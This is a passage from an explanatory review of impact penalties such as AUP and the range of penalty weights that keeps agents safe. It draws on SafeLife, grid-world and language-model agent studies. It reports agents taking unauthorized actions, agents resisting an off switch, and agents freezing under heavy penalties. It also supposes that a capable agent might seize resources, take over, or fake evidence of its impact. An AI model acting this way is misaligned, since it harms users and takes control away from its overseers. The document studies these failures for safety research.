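The penalty worked worst in levels where the agent only had to find the exit. A weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels it completed from 64% to 6.7%, and damage to green patterns rose slightly, from 62% to 65%. That weight was already too high here, although it was only a tenth of the best weight for creating and removing patterns. The penalty may have worked so badly partly because these agents had no memory and easily got caught in loops, even without a penalty.

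Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got better results in the same game with AUP. They used a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network trained on scenes from random exploration. In easy creation levels, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half the side effects. It was more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at 1 and 5, so the upper edge was below 1. They tried no weight between 0 and 0.1 in this comparison, so the lower edge could be anywhere in that range and the width of the band is unknown.

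Separate runs used a penalty weight of 0.1 in four level types, with settings that had been adjusted only on the easiest creation levels. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained the same way but without a penalty.

| Level type | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy creation | Higher | 28% as many |
| Easy removal | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Harder creation | Lower | 63% as many |
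| Creation with random growth | 11% higher | 39% as many |

A single penalty weight reduced side effects in all four tasks, which is the best evidence from these experiments that a safe band can stay the same when the task changes. But the tasks all come from one game, and the results also varied with the levels the program generated. The choice of impact measure mattered at least as much as the choice of weight. In levels with random growth, an agent penalized for every change from the starting state usually earned no reward.

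### Recent experiments

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, applied a penalty before the agent had a task. The agent practiced by itself until it had learned 16 skills, such as fetching an object or walking to a particular spot. For each skill, it earned reward for changing one thing and lost reward for changing anything else. The agent then learned a task using these skills and its ordinary moves, with no penalty.

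One experiment varied the weight in a grid world where treasure lies in a patch of mud. A muddy agent leaves mud on every clean square it crosses until it washes in a puddle. To succeed, it has to collect the treasure and reach the far corner while dirtying fewer than five squares. Agents that practiced with a weight of zero couldn't do this. Performance generally improved as the weight rose, then fell slightly at the highest weights.

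Exceeding this upper limit hurts performance much less than in the older experiments, where too large a weight stopped the agent altogether. This is probably because no penalty applies once the agent starts the task, so it gains nothing by staying idle. Too large a weight leaves the agent with skills that are less useful, but it still has a reason to use them. Applying the penalty this way may be better when nobody knows the right weight, although the experiment covers only one small world.

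The band can also move while an agent is working. In a grid world where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, Overman and Bayati found that no fixed weight suited both seasons.

Varying the penalty weight would be more informative in language-model agents, which already do office work and write software. Two studies from October 2026 measure side effects in such agents, but neither varies a penalty weight. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an action the user had not authorized, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap.

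Models that completed similar shares of the tasks differed by a factor of up to 4.7 in how often they took unauthorized actions. Many of these actions therefore seem unnecessary for the work. This is encouraging for the catastrophe gap argument, because a penalty can only select a careful plan if one exists. But these are differences between models, so they don't show how any one model would respond to a heavier penalty.

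*The Helpful Agent Problem* compares a penalty on harmful favors with no penalty, but tests no weights in between. The experimenters also tried an automatic check that told agents about errors their earlier actions had caused. Two versions of this feedback cut the rate of harm among the trap requests from 43.9% to 25.5% and 20.7%, about as much as the penalty did. The penalty made agents less helpful, but feedback raised the share of favors they granted from 77.5% to 82.5% and 87%. This suggests the agents did much of the harm because they hadn't foreseen it. A penalty of any weight can't do much to prevent such harm, since an agent has to predict an effect before it can take it into account.

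### From small harms to catastrophes

The safe band can be narrow for small harms and wide for catastrophes. Suppose the factory agent could also improve the production line carelessly, denting a machine. The careful plan has a task score of 0.5 and an impact of 1, and the careless plan has a score of 0.52 and an impact of 1.1. The agent prefers the careful plan only if the weight is above 0.02 / 0.1, or 0.2. The upper edge is still 0.5, so the band for preventing the dent is only 2.5-fold. The band for preventing the agent from seizing the world's steel is ninefold, because seizing the steel adds far more impact per unit of extra score.

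The narrow band in SafeLife is weak evidence against the catastrophe gap argument. An agent can damage a green pattern by walking through it, so the careful and careless routes may differ very little in impact. Turner's tenfold figure compares useful work with gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, and no agent in these worlds can gain that much power.

For the same reason, a wide band in a grid world would be weak evidence that a band exists for catastrophes. A takeover could raise an agent's score on a hard task enormously more than breaking a vase, which might save it a few steps. A more capable agent might also lower its impact score by building a helper or faking the evidence of what it had done, which the agents in these tests couldn't do.

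The tests are better at exposing bad measures than at showing that a good one is safe. If a measure gives the same score to two ways of moving a box that it should tell apart, there is little reason to trust it with actions that could cause a catastrophe. The off-switch world is the most relevant to catastrophes because the agent has to let people stop it. The one-step version of AUP failed that test at every penalty weight that left the goal worth reaching, while the version that looked further ahead passed. This is a success for the method, but the agent could resist only by touching a switch, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work on an agent with more ways to resist.

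### The weight in training and the agent's own trade-off

The 2018 post that proposed AUP now opens with Turner's later warning that a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue its reward. During training, a program calculates u − λI for what the agent did, then adjusts the agent's neural network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The trained network doesn't have to contain λ or calculate impact.

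Suppose the factory's owner trains an agent with a weight of 0.3, in a simulation where it can only do nothing or carefully improve the production line. An agent that acts as if its weight were 0.3 improves the line and earns a reward of 0.2. An agent that acts as if its weight were 0.01 does the same and earns the same, so training can't select one over the other. If they later get the chance to seize the world's steel, the first agent refuses and the second seizes it. Another agent might have no consistent trade-off, having learned only to repair whatever machine is in front of it.

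Including small harms in training can narrow the range of penalty weights the agent might act on. If the simulation also includes the careless plan, an agent that acts as if its weight were 0.01 will dent the machine and earn 0.19 instead of 0.2. Training then pushes it toward more careful behavior. But it may learn to avoid dents without learning to avoid impact in general, and the simulation wouldn't reveal the difference.

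The SafeLife results show that trained agents don't always find the best plan under the formula. If they did, adding a penalty could never raise their task score, because the plan with the highest u − λI can't have a higher u than the plan with the highest u. Yet in two of the four level types, agents with a penalty earned more task reward than those without one. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agents toward better ways of doing the task.

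The training schedule also mattered. The penalty weight started at 0.001 and rose gradually, so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became heavy. An agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has had time to adapt settles on doing nothing. Two agents with the same final weight can therefore behave differently because of how the weight changed during training, which the formula u − λI does not capture.

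Wainwright and Eckersley found that their agents often made mistakes, some of which disrupted the board. Lindner and colleagues' analysis of impact penalties excludes side effects caused by such mistakes, because it covers only those that would remain if the agent had found the best possible policy for its reward.

The gap between training and behavior can also help the designer. In another experiment, Colaço Carr and colleagues gave agents a task reward that did not depend on whether they trampled plants. Agents that had learned their skills under a penalty still avoided the plants after the penalty was gone. It is much less clear whether agents would keep such habits if they could gain a great deal by breaking them.

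Turner's warning doesn't apply in the same way to agents that plan. Most of the agents that Turner and colleagues compared in 2019 were planners, which used a perfect model of their world to find the best plan up to nine steps ahead. For the AUP planners, λ is the actual trade-off the agent makes, because the program multiplies each impact by λ before it chooses. The theorem about the safe band describes such agents. A designer could also apply the theorem to a language model by having the model suggest plans and a separate program pick the one with the highest u − λI.

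Even so, some part of a planner usually depends on training. The 2019 planners had perfect models of their tiny worlds, but they took their estimates of attainable utility from the agent that learned by trial and error. A planner in the real world would also need a trained model to predict the effects of its plans. The program would apply the weight exactly as the designer intended, but the scores and impacts could be wrong. If a language model suggested the plans, it could leave out the safest one or describe a dangerous one as harmless.
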